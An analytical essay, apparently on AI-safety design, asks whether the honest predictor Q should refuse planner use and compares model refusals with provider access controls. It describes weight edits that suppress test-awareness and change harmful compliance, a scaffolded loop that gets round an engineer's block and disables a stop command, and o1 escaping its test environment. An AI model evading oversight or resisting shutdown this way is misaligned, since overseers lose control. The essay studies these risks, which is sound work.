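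Li and colleagues deliberately avoided distinguishing programs from people. They dropped one of Needham and colleagues' questions because it assumed that real use always involves a human user, which would mislabel automated traffic such as a program that sorts email. Several of their own questions put a person and a "downstream system" in the same category. A model could therefore get a perfect score on their benchmark without recognising planner use.

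A closer comparison is identifying which model wrote a text. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed models a single response and asked which of five model families had produced it. The responses included mathematical solutions, computer code, summaries and answers to political questions. Many models recognised their own family more than 90 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was 33.8 per cent for models released before the guessing model's training data ended, and 14.9 per cent for newer ones. Random guessing would score 20 per cent.

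This matters if a second model writes the planner's queries, because that model's style could reveal the program. But a detector that relied on style would keep falling behind new models. Choi and colleagues also found that models adapted their answers to a judge's preferences when they knew which model the judge was. LawZero wants to keep that sort of attention to the asker out of Q.

### Noticing without acting on it

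A model can carry information about its situation without using it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 200 prompts from real conversations with 200 from tests. For every model in the study, a simple linear classifier could separate the two groups using the model's internal activity. The separation became much clearer after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good responses. Yet when six models produced 3,000 responses each, more than 93.9 per cent of the responses contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested.

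So a model might represent the difference between a planner and a person and still answer both the same way. To get a refusal, developers would have to make the model decline when it recognises a planner, or write code outside the model that reads its internal activity and issues the refusal.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied what happens when researchers strengthen or weaken this kind of recognition. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with the requests in each pair differing only in that one mentioned a realistic website and the other an obviously made-up one. Three open models, each with about 32 billion parameters, responded to the requests, and another model marked the passages of their reasoning about whether the user was testing them.

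Abdelnabi and Salem then trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activity during those passages. The classifiers distinguished them from ordinary passages with 92.7 to 95.4 per cent accuracy. This is the accuracy of detecting that a model is considering whether it is being tested, not the accuracy of the model's own guess. They then edited the models by finding the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with the classifier's direction and adding or subtracting a small multiple of that direction.

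In the model QwQ-32B, the share of responses that mentioned a possible test fell from 17.7 to 0.81 per cent after an edit in one direction, and rose to 57.9 per cent after an edit in the other. The experiments needed only one machine with four graphics processors. If Q's recognition of planners depended on a similar internal direction, somebody with the weights could probably weaken it with similarly little hardware and without full retraining. This is a further reason to doubt that refusal works wherever the model runs.

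The edits also changed how often the models carried out harmful requests, but not always in the same direction. On requests with made-up targets, the models complied more when Abdelnabi and Salem made them more aware of tests. On requests with realistic targets, the effect varied between models, and Qwen3-32B complied about twice as often after the edit that made it less aware of tests. Developers therefore can't count on a model to become more cautious or refuse just because it recognises its situation.

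The findings about agents that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite are also a problem for declining planner work. If models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out inside a scaffold, then a refusal of planner work has to hold up in the setting where other refusals have failed. Training the model inside one scaffold would help, but they point out that customers can put it into any number of others.

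### Instructions for models that are built to act

Developers of deployed assistants have already had to decide how a model should behave when a program uses it. Unlike LawZero, they intend their models to act as agents.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models are intended to behave, treats automated use as normal (OpenAI, 2025). According to the Spec, some developers use the models to add intelligence to their software, and an application then consumes the output and usually needs it in a precise format. When a developer connects through OpenAI's API, the assistant "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. Developers can also submit any sequence of messages, including replies attributed to the assistant that it never wrote.

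This is a problem for the missing-check rule. Even a model that receives the full conversation can't reliably detect whether a person is present, and a log of earlier steps may be invented.

OpenAI wants the model to act with care. Its *Model Release Notes* summarise two principles it added in September 2025 for agents that take actions in the world. The assistant should stay within a scope of autonomy that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, like a consultant working to a contract. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model in an agentic setting to fill in missing details itself while controlling side effects.

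The Model Spec has an example of a careless goal much like the database operator's. A user says "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider what the user probably meant and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. An assistant that followed these principles in the outage would restore the backup, or at least warn the operator before switching off the access checks, and it wouldn't need to refuse the job.

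Q can't take this middle course by itself. It returns one probability for one statement, so it can't mention a side effect that nobody included in a query or find out what the operator meant. Because it can only answer or decline, it would have to refuse in many cases that an assistant could handle with a warning. The scaffold could supply the warnings by attaching harm forecasts, but then Q wouldn't need to recognise planner use.

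### The cost of refusing

Planner use includes much useful work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment on machine-learning competitions in which a scaffold raised the share of a model's solutions that beat the median human from 13.6 to 59.1 per cent. Customers would notice if a predictor refused to work in scaffolds, because they would lose gains of this kind.

If Q declines, the operator would probably turn to another model, since replacing the model in a scaffold takes little work. The replacement may be a language model that training has given goals nobody specified, which is the danger LawZero designed Q to avoid. A less honest planner might then restore the database. A refusal improves safety only if the task goes undone or goes to something safer, and neither seems likely for ordinary commercial tasks. A refusal has a better chance of preventing harm when the task is rare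 and dangerous, because few models are good enough to help with it.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose Q could recognise planners as well as the best model in Li and colleagues' study could recognise tests, with an AUROC of 0.89. If the scores for planners and for everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, Q could catch about 81 per cent of planners' queries while wrongly refusing about 19 per cent of the rest. If 100 out of 1,000 queries came from planners, Q would correctly refuse 81 and wrongly refuse 171, so about two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes.

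If the errors were independent, an engineer who sent ten questions during an outage would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one refusal. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a person whose style resembles a program's would get refusals repeatedly while others got none. That may be worse, because the people most likely to write like a program are engineers with logs to paste in, who also most need an answer.

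A provider can trade false alarms against missed planners by choosing when to refuse. Let p be the probability that a query comes from a planner that Q ought to refuse, F the cost of refusing somebody wrongly, and M the cost of answering such a planner. Refusing is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

If answering the planner would do nine times as much damage as a wrong refusal, the provider should refuse whenever p is above 0.1. For the weekend in Porto, a wrong refusal might do four times as much damage as helping a planner, so the provider should refuse only when p is above 0.8. No single threshold suits both cases, so even a provider that starts with the blanket rule has a reason to move towards the high-stakes rule.

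The number p could come from Q itself. The scaffold would ask Q for the probability of a statement such as "a program will act on this answer and nobody will check it first", and withhold the answer if that probability was too high. Q would remain an honest predictor, because recognising planner use would be just another forecast. But anyone could avoid the refusal by running Q without the scaffold. To prevent this, developers would have to train Q itself to refuse, which would make its answers depend on who is asking.

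Neither version deals with reworded requests. Someone who wants a plan can often get the same information by asking questions that look like plain forecasts, and a stateless predictor has little to tell these apart from other people's questions. Widening the rule to catch them would make Q refuse more of the forecasts it exists to provide. The refusals would therefore mainly affect people who don't try to avoid them. These include the careless database operator, whom a refusal might well help, and the engineer with a log to paste in.

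## The case for restricting access instead of changing the model's answers

A single query gives a model very little evidence about whether it is being used as a planner. The company that runs the model also knows which account sent the query, who pays for the account and what else the account has sent. On this view, Q should give everyone the same answers, and the company should decide who may build agents on it.

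Bengio and colleagues (2025) give some support to this position. They stress that technical solutions alone can't stop people from turning the Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, and that preventing this also requires legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

Access rules don't change Q's training, so they don't conflict with LawZero's idea of honesty. They can also take effect before a task begins. If a company never gets permission to connect its maintenance program to Q, no repair is left half finished, whereas a refusal on the fifth round of a repair may leave a decrypted file behind.

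### What a provider can require

Terms of use are the cheapest measure. LawZero could forbid customers from letting Q's numbers trigger actions that no person has approved. Careful companies would probably comply, and a provider that discovered a violation would have grounds to close the account. But the terms only work on people who read them and care. Identity checks strengthen the terms somewhat, because an identified customer can expect consequences after causing serious harm. The checks take time, require the provider to hold personal documents, and exclude people without suitable ones. They also don't prevent careless goals, since the database operator would pass the check.

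Rate limits cap the number of queries an account can send, and their effect depends on how a program plans. The maintenance program needs three queries to choose a repair. The search that looks four actions ahead needs 1,554, and spelling out a 200-word plan from Q's probabilities takes about 3,200. A limit of 500 queries a day would not affect the maintenance program, but the search would take more than three days and the written plan more than six. The same limit would be far too low for a company that uses Q to check its own agents' actions, which is the first use LawZero intends for Q. The provider would therefore have to find out what each account is for and set its limit accordingly.

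A provider can also restrict what its interface returns, either by offering an endpoint (an address where a service accepts queries) that returns only probabilities or by refusing to produce tool calls. Both restrictions matter for an ordinary language model, because most scaffolds rely on the model to write out the next action, but customers then lose most of what makes the model useful in an agent. The restrictions change almost nothing for Q, since it returns only probabilities anyway and the customer's own program runs the tools.

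Rounding the probabilities would go further, but it wouldn't help. Rounded to the nearest tenth, the three repairs score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so the maintenance program still switches off the access checks. The leak risks of 0.02 and 0.03 both become zero. Guardrails depend on small probabilities, so rounding would hurt them more than it would hurt planners.

A provider can also change the software around Q by requiring every answer to pass through a guardrail that customers can't switch off. This blocks the answers that the guardrail classifies as harmful, but LawZero's rule needs three estimates for each answer instead of one, which roughly triples the computation. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the model it guards.

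A stricter provider could answer queries about actions only when they come from scaffolds it has approved. A reviewer of the maintenance program would see that its goal doesn't mention customer data. The provider could also run the human approval step itself instead of taking the customer's word for it. This measure would probably help the database operator most, but it is slow and expensive because every new version of a program needs another review, and small customers may not be able to wait.

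Staged access means giving a model to a few vetted organisations first and to others later, as safeguards improve. It limits early damage and gives everyone else time to prepare. Meanwhile, people outside the first group go without the model, including many who would have used it well.

### Patterns across queries

A provider needs a way to notice when customers break its rules. Besides its rapid burst of near-identical queries, the maintenance program would leave several other traces in the logs. Each later round of queries begins with a record of what the program did and what happened, so an action's result appears in the logs soon after the answer that led to it. If a company runs the program from several accounts, those accounts may share a payment card and send queries with similar timing.

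Evidence of this kind has already exposed large operations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its rules and training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. The three campaigns produced more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

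That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so the links between accounts were important. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. One typical prompt, which set Claude up as an expert data analyst, looked harmless by itself but became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic traced the campaigns to the laboratories through network addresses and request metadata, and it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It has since built more detectors, tightened its checks on some types of account, and begun sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities.

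Use as a planner is much harder to detect. The whole database outage might involve only a dozen queries, and a provider may not even know that they belong together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company has "no reliable way" to group separate requests to its API, the interface that programs use, into the sessions of a single agent. It can follow whole sessions only in its own products, such as its coding agent, Claude Code. It also can't always tell real actions from simulated ones. For example, it doesn't know whether the financial trades that Claude orders go through, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data are security tests.

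Grouping should be easier for Q. Because Q is stateless, the maintenance program has to send its history with every query, and each round adds a new result to that history. A provider could match these histories and reconstruct the loop fairly reliably. It would have to keep customers' queries for a while, along with whatever their server logs contain, and some customers would not accept that.

### Why most alarms would be false

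Reconstructing a loop shows that a program is using Q to choose actions, but not that the program is doing harm, and harmful programs are presumably rare.

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of sessions are harmful agents, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of all other sessions. Out of a million sessions, 1,000 are harmful and the detector flags 950 of those. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged session is harmful is therefore

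P(harmful | flagged) = 950 / (950 + 19,980) ≈ 0.045.

Only about 4.5 per cent of flagged sessions are harmful. Catching every harmful agent would raise that share to just 4.8 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions instead of 2 per cent, nearly half of the sessions it flagged would be harmful.

How a provider should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At these rates, stopping every flagged session makes sense only if letting a harmful one continue is more than 21 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. That could easily be true of sessions about dangerous pathogens, but hardly ever of sessions about train times. Weaker evidence can justify a milder response, such as a stricter guardrail or a request for identification. Providers should also be careful about cutting off a program in the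 middle of a repair, for the same reason that applies to guardrails.

A second check would remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first, made its errors independently, and examined only flagged sessions, it would leave 903 harmful sessions and 400 harmless ones flagged. That means 69 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though, and a hospital with unusual software might fail both checks every time.

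People could do the second check instead. At ten minutes each, 20,930 flagged sessions would take about 3,500 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. A provider could staff that review for a million sessions but would struggle to do so for a billion. The reviewers would also read many harmless customers' records.

### Anthropic's restrictions in 2026

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans' normal allowance in other companies' harnesses. It started with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. According to the customer email reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, the policy applied to all third-party harnesses and would soon reach the others. Subscribers could keep using these tools if they paid for "extra usage". Subscriptions still covered Anthropic's own products, Claude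 Code and Claude Cowork. The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced increases of up to 50 times their previous monthly cost.

The reasons were at least partly commercial. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic hadn't built its subscriptions for the way these tools use them. In May the company softened the policy by bringing back support for outside agent tools on paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026). Zed (2026), whose users run Claude Code through its software, gave 15 June as the date the two kinds of usage would separate.

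Anthropic was charging for third-party agents, not banning them, so anyone who could pay could have kept running a harmful one. Still, the episode suggests that a provider can treat at least the best-known scaffolds differently from its own. It also illustrates two problems with approved scaffolds. Restrictions can send customers elsewhere, and Axios described OpenAI using the dispute to attract Anthropic's heaviest users. A company that sells its own scaffold also has an interest in hindering competing ones, even when it has good safety reasons for a rule.

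Safety was the main reason for a restriction that Anthropic announced three days later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, all of which were to use the model for defence. Willison (2026), a software developer, summarised the reasoning as giving the whole industry time to prepare.

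Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted better safeguards first, so that people could eventually use models of the same class safely. Developing them took about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains.

On 6 October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives verified security professionals advanced cyber capabilities and blocks fewer of their requests. Security teams apply for whichever of its three tiers suits their work. The programme is the best example of access rules doing something a model can't do alone, which is to verify who is asking. The same query about exploiting a flaw may be dangerous from a stranger and routine from the engineer who has to fix it.

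A provider could treat Q the same way. Q would compute 55 per cent for the toxin query whoever sent it, but the deployment layer would use a higher threshold α for a verified toxicologist than for an anonymous account. Somebody would then have to decide who counts as a toxicologist. Anthropic suggests that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the right place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also decide who qualifies for access, which would reduce the conflict of interest.

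### What a ban would cost

A provider could avoid most of these judgements by forbidding programs from using its model to choose actions. The cost would depend on how much of its business already comes from such programs. Anthropic has published more about this than most companies.

In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77 per cent of business uses of its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50 per cent of uses of its chat product. Automation still dominated API traffic in November (Anthropic, 2026). Its share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but API work was still far more likely than chat to consist of instructions that Claude carried out with little human input (Anthropic, 2026). Automated sales outreach and automated trading and market monitoring had each at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. By June, Anthropic (2026) described Claude sessions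 in general as increasingly made up of long-running agentic tasks.

These figures overstate the number of planners, because "automation" includes any task that someone hands over with little further input. A request to translate a document counts. Data on tool calls come closer to the question. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, Anthropic found that

- 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way;
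- 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions;
- 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer;
- nearly half were for software engineering.

Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported a person who wasn't there, so probably more than a quarter of the calls had nobody involved. Some customers may still review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it. People took part in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, but 67 per cent on complex ones.

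A ban on unsupervised planners would therefore stop a large amount of ordinary work, most of it low-risk and reversible. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would take much less time. At two minutes per decision, approving 1,000 tool calls takes more than 33 hours, while approving the eight irreversible ones takes 16 minutes. The provider would need to recognise those eight, and Q could help by estimating whether anyone could undo each action. Anthropic warns against rules that make people approve every action, because such rules create friction without necessarily improving safety.

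### Published weights

All these controls depend on queries passing through the provider's servers. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without an account, a log, a rate limit or a guardrail. Laws still apply, but the authorities have to find that person without the provider's records. Bengio and colleagues accept that regulations and treaties can reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of hostile actors building a dangerous agent. They give this as one reason humanity might eventually need a safe, superintelligent agent to defend itself.

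LawZero could keep Q's weights private, but the benefit would depend on what other models people could download. Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it expected comparable abilities to spread before long, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. If open models took six months to catch up, defenders would have until about October before anyone could download a similar model. That would be a useful amount of time if they spent it fixing software.

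Distillation may help open models catch up, which gives providers another reason to look for it. But Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. A provider thinking of restricting planners should likewise find out how much access to its model contributes to the harm it hopes to prevent. Keeping the maintenance program away from Q would prevent very little, because models that anyone can download are already good enough to rank three repairs. Restrictions can prevent more harm when a task is dangerous and only the newest closed models can do it, but only until open models catch up.

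## Is an honest predictor in a loop as dangerous as a trained agent?

The five views disagree most about how dangerous an honest predictor becomes once a program puts it in a loop. If Q in a loop is much safer than an agent that got its goals from training, answering the maintenance program is worthwhile, because the operator would otherwise use something more dangerous. If the two are about equally dangerous, the case for declining or restricting access is stronger.

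The most direct debate on this question took place in 2025, in the comments under the announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Raymond D raised the objection about classifying chess moves, and Matt MacDermott answered with a separate argument for the paper's conclusion.

### Answers selected for truth

Another commenter claimed that an AI is already an agent if people plan to act on its advice, which MacDermott thinks is clearly false. Powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them. An agent's outputs therefore have to change with how people will respond, whereas an oracle's outputs only have to meet a standard, such as truth, that doesn't depend on the response.

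Suppose a wary operator changes the maintenance program so that it carries out the repair with the lowest score. An agent that secretly preferred to have the access checks off, and knew about the change, would give the lowest score to the repair that turns them off. Q would still give that repair 0.93, so the program would restart the server instead.

MacDermott sets self-fulfilling forecasts aside and makes the large assumption that developers have built the oracle they intended. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that ignores the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody yet knew how to make one more likely through training. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is an attempt at such a method.

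MacDermott also argues that some kinds of training are more likely than others to produce a dangerous agent. The risk grows with

- how much the training signal depends on outcomes;
- how long a period those outcomes cover;
- how tight the feedback is between the system and the world;
- how much of the world lies between the model and the outcomes.

At one extreme, a system takes many actions a second for years and is trained on a company's share price. Reinforcement learning for current language models, which rewards them for good results, is far from that extreme. At the other extreme, training scores only the output itself, as it does for Q. MacDermott thinks the first kind of training is almost guaranteed to produce a powerful agent, while the second is much less likely to but still could.

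A model that learns by copying an agent's outputs is an exception. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train a student model to reproduce what a scaffold and a model of the student's size do together. If LawZero trained Q to copy the maintenance program in this way, the goal could end up in Q's weights instead of in a readable line of code.

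*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a good reason to doubt that a model trained for results will remain a docile tool, but it is much weaker evidence about Q, whose training never rewards results.

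Another commenter suggested that if a predictor needs far more computing than an agent to reach the same ability, the extra computing might bring back some of the agency its training was meant to avoid. The commenter wasn't sure whether anyone could settle this without experiments.

### The chess classifier and accidental agents

Raymond D objected that a classifier of chess moves plays chess once someone treats its classifications as moves, even though nothing inside it has changed.

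This is right about chess, and an opponent would have no reason to care where the goal is. But the people who made the labels supplied the goal, because a label such as "good move" means a move that helps to win. With Q, the goal comes from the query, and a programmer can replace "win" with "lose" in one line. The example therefore shows that a system can pursue a goal without a goal-directed model, but not that such a system is as hard to correct as a trained agent.

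Raymond D also thinks that people can make an agent by accident, because a consistent causal path from an oracle's answers to the world is enough, even without a feedback loop. Suppose a company's engineers get into the habit of carrying out whichever repair Q scores highest. The engineers and Q together then behave much like a maintenance program, though nobody has written one.

Another commenter on MacDermott's argument made the related point that connecting an oracle's answers to the world at random would probably be fine, but many people want to use them in obvious ways, such as asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it. In practice, almost nobody will choose the repair with the lowest score.

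Raymond D's third worry is that a model trained to predict agents over long periods will learn how agents achieve their goals. This is plainly true, and LawZero wants Q to predict planning and deception. Raymond D adds that the knowledge might "jump the gap", so that a model that predicts deceptive agents starts to deceive people itself. That is more speculative, because it requires some reason for training to favour this change, and LawZero's safety bound depends on there being almost no such reason.

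Raymond D also suspects that several models of the world could fit the data equally well, so a superintelligent predictor could choose which set of answers to give. A Bayesian posterior would average over those models instead of picking one, but this reply is incomplete because Q only approximates that posterior.

Raymond D and MacDermott ended up closer than they first appeared. Raymond D called the research promising and agreed that LawZero's proposals push away from agency, but expected the safeguards to fail against superhuman abilities. MacDermott conceded that putting an oracle in a feedback loop could, in principle, easily produce dangerous agency, just as long-horizon reinforcement learning can. Asking the oracle for a single plan seemed much less worrying to MacDermott. The maintenance program is a feedback loop, so MacDermott's concession about feedback loops applies to it.

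### How a loop resists interference

MacDermott's test also applies to the whole system. Suppose a security engineer notices what the maintenance program is doing and removes its permission to switch off the access checks. The program records the failure and asks a second model for new suggestions, which proposes switching off the checks through an old administrator account. Q honestly gives this a 0.88 chance of success, compared with 0.80 for restoring the backup, and the program uses the account. The system has got round the engineer, even though none of Q's answers were chosen for that purpose.

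The same thing can happen if someone tries to stop the program. Suppose the operator has a 10 per cent chance of shutting it down early, which would leave the database down. A repair's probability of success then falls from 0.93 to 0.9 × 0.93 ≈ 0.84. If the second model proposes a plan that disables the stop command first, Q's honest prediction for it will be near 0.93, and the program will choose that plan.

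Bengio and colleagues (2026) explain the danger of implicit goals by citing theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking help with almost any goal. Those arguments apply equally to a goal written into a scaffold. Both failures are possible when a second model invents its own options, but a fixed menu of three harmless repairs would prevent them.

### Three sources of danger

Much of the disagreement comes from combining three dangers, only one of which honesty removes.

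| Source of danger | Example | Does honesty remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden goal in the model | The model wants the checks off, so it understates the risk of a leak | Yes |
| The goal written into the scaffold | A saboteur stores "still down in the morning" | No |
| Side effects that the goal leaves out | The operator's goal doesn't mention customer data | No, but a query can reveal them |

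Honesty also helps indirectly with the other two. A guardrail can rely on Q's estimate of a leak, and an auditor can learn from Q where the saboteur's goal would lead. A trained agent with a hidden goal might give them both false figures, and would have the most reason to when the figures mattered most.

How much safer honesty makes a loop depends on how much of the risk comes from hidden goals. Suppose that, over a year, the probability of serious harm is 5 per cent from hidden goals, 1 per cent from bad goals in scaffolds, and 2 per cent from side effects. If these are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 7.8 per cent, and removing hidden goals reduces it to 3.0 per cent. If the risk is instead 2 per cent from hidden goals and 5 per cent from side effects, the total is the same, but removing hidden goals reduces it only to about 6 per cent.

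For database repairs, side effects are probably the larger danger today. Hidden goals could matter much more in a highly capable model, because it would be better at concealing them and could do more to achieve them.

### Gwern on why tools lose to agents

Even if predictors are safer, people may want more from them than answers. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues, partly on economic grounds, that AIs that only inform people will lose out to AIs that act.

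1. People want outcomes, and they want answers only as a means to them.
2. A person who approves every answer slows the system down and, as AI improves, eventually makes it worse.
3. Competition rewards whoever removes that person.

If human checking takes up half the time needed for each decision, no improvement in the AI can make the process more than twice as fast. Gwern estimates that by around 2007, victories in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is good evidence that people will build loops, but it doesn't show how dangerous the loops will be.

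The second half is about intelligence. An agent can also learn to predict better, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. Suppose a valve fails above some unknown pressure between 0 and 1,000 units. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time finds the limit to within one unit in 10 tests, while testing at random would take on the order of a thousand. Gwern's best example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

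Gwern gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration.

As an argument about danger, it is weakest in its unstated premise that these benefits require training the model itself on outcomes. A scaffold could use Q's estimates to choose each valve test, and LawZero could add the results to a later model's dataset as ordinary evidence. AlphaGo is a harder case for LawZero to answer, because its superhuman play came from training on victories. The proof also compares the best possible tools and agents, which may differ from the ones developers can train.

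*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a stronger claim, that no amount of data reveals what causes what unless the learner takes actions or makes causal assumptions. One commenter replied that good assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The objection also applies less to Q in a loop, because the program acts and Q learns from the results, but that knowledge comes from running an agent.

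### Veedrac on answers that contain agents

Veedrac (2022) argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that a model's own answers could produce an agent. In Veedrac's story, a user asks a language model with no wants and no memory how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short script that prompts the model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. If the user runs the script, the resulting programs might improve one another until they form a powerful agent.

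The argument has five steps.

1. A model that is very good at general tasks finds answers that work extremely well.
2. For ambitious goals, some of the best answers involve building an agent.
3. Such a model will therefore sometimes answer with an agent, even if it has no goals.
4. Somebody runs the answer.
5. The agent can then use all of the model's ability, even if the code around it is crude.

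*Tools want to become agents* explains the second step by arguing that the best plan makes good use of everything its owner has, and the most effective of those resources may be the AI itself. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the same point with the example of an AI that is asked how to cure cancer and includes building an agent among the steps.

Veedrac concedes that a non-agent is much safer if the user decides not to run the script, because an agent would be trying to get the user to run it. The fourth step is therefore doubtful when a person reads the answers, but nearly automatic in a loop.

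The first premise is the weakest. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it would mostly suggest what people suggest. Veedrac acknowledges that nothing in training optimised the model to give answers far beyond those it learned from. One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that the essay presents a high-level intuition as an argument.

The premise is more plausible for a program that ranks Q's estimates of P(goal | do(action)), because the program can pick an option that no person would have tried. But Q can't write Veedrac's script, so a second model would have to propose it, and a guardrail could then query Q about the script's other effects. The argument is a good reason to worry about a careless loop with an inventive second model, but a weaker reason to worry about the predictor itself.

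### Training to act can make prediction worse

Some evidence suggests a trade-off between predicting and acting. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They measured how well each model predicted the next word in nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent BBC articles and conversations with chatbots.

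The RLHF models were consistently worse, even on the conversations, which resemble what RLHF prepares a model for. They still did worse after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on the same collections.

RLHF might have distorted the probabilities without changing how the models ranked candidate words. To check, the researchers had models guess the last word of narrative passages and scored only how they ranked the candidates. The smaller Llama 2 model guessed the right word 68.4 per cent of the time before RLHF and 56.7 per cent afterwards. The larger model's accuracy fell only from 67.6 to 66.5 per cent, but its average number of wrong guesses rose from 6.2 to 8.6.

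Li and colleagues think a model has to make its own future predictable to write or act coherently over a long stretch. When RLHF models continued their own text, they gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models. A good predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty instead. The researchers suspect this trade-off between predicting and acting is fundamental for a model of fixed size, and suggest having a predictor help a separate model decide how to act.

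This supports LawZero's decision not to train Q on results. But the study covered only two model families and one type of training, on models that are now old, and it measured accuracy, not danger. More accurate estimates would also make Q a better planner for a saboteur.

### What a scaffold adds to a fixed model

If scaffolds add little, Q might make a poor agent and therefore a fairly safe one. Recent measurements of their effect vary widely.

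The largest scaffold effects come from tasks with many steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning. On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this.

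*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports similar gains on 17 long tasks. Its scaffold raised Opus 4.7's mean score from 0.680 in Claude Code to 0.809, and raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's from 0.524 to 0.733. The biggest improvements were mostly on tasks where the model had done badly before.

Other studies found almost no difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared specialised coding scaffolds with METR's own general ones by estimating how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than ReAct, a very simple loop, in 50.7 per cent of random resamplings of the results, about what chance would give. With GPT-5, Codex did better than METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent.

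*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 per cent, and the scaffold 0.3 per cent. Better models can make the scaffold matter less. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding scores ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent across scaffolds, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent.

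These studies compare one loop with another, so they don't measure how much a loop adds to a model that has none. On tasks that require repeated actions, that gain would be far larger than the differences between loops. Because those differences are small, the studies suggest that a simple loop often provides most of the benefit, so the fact that the maintenance program is crude is no reason to think it's safe.

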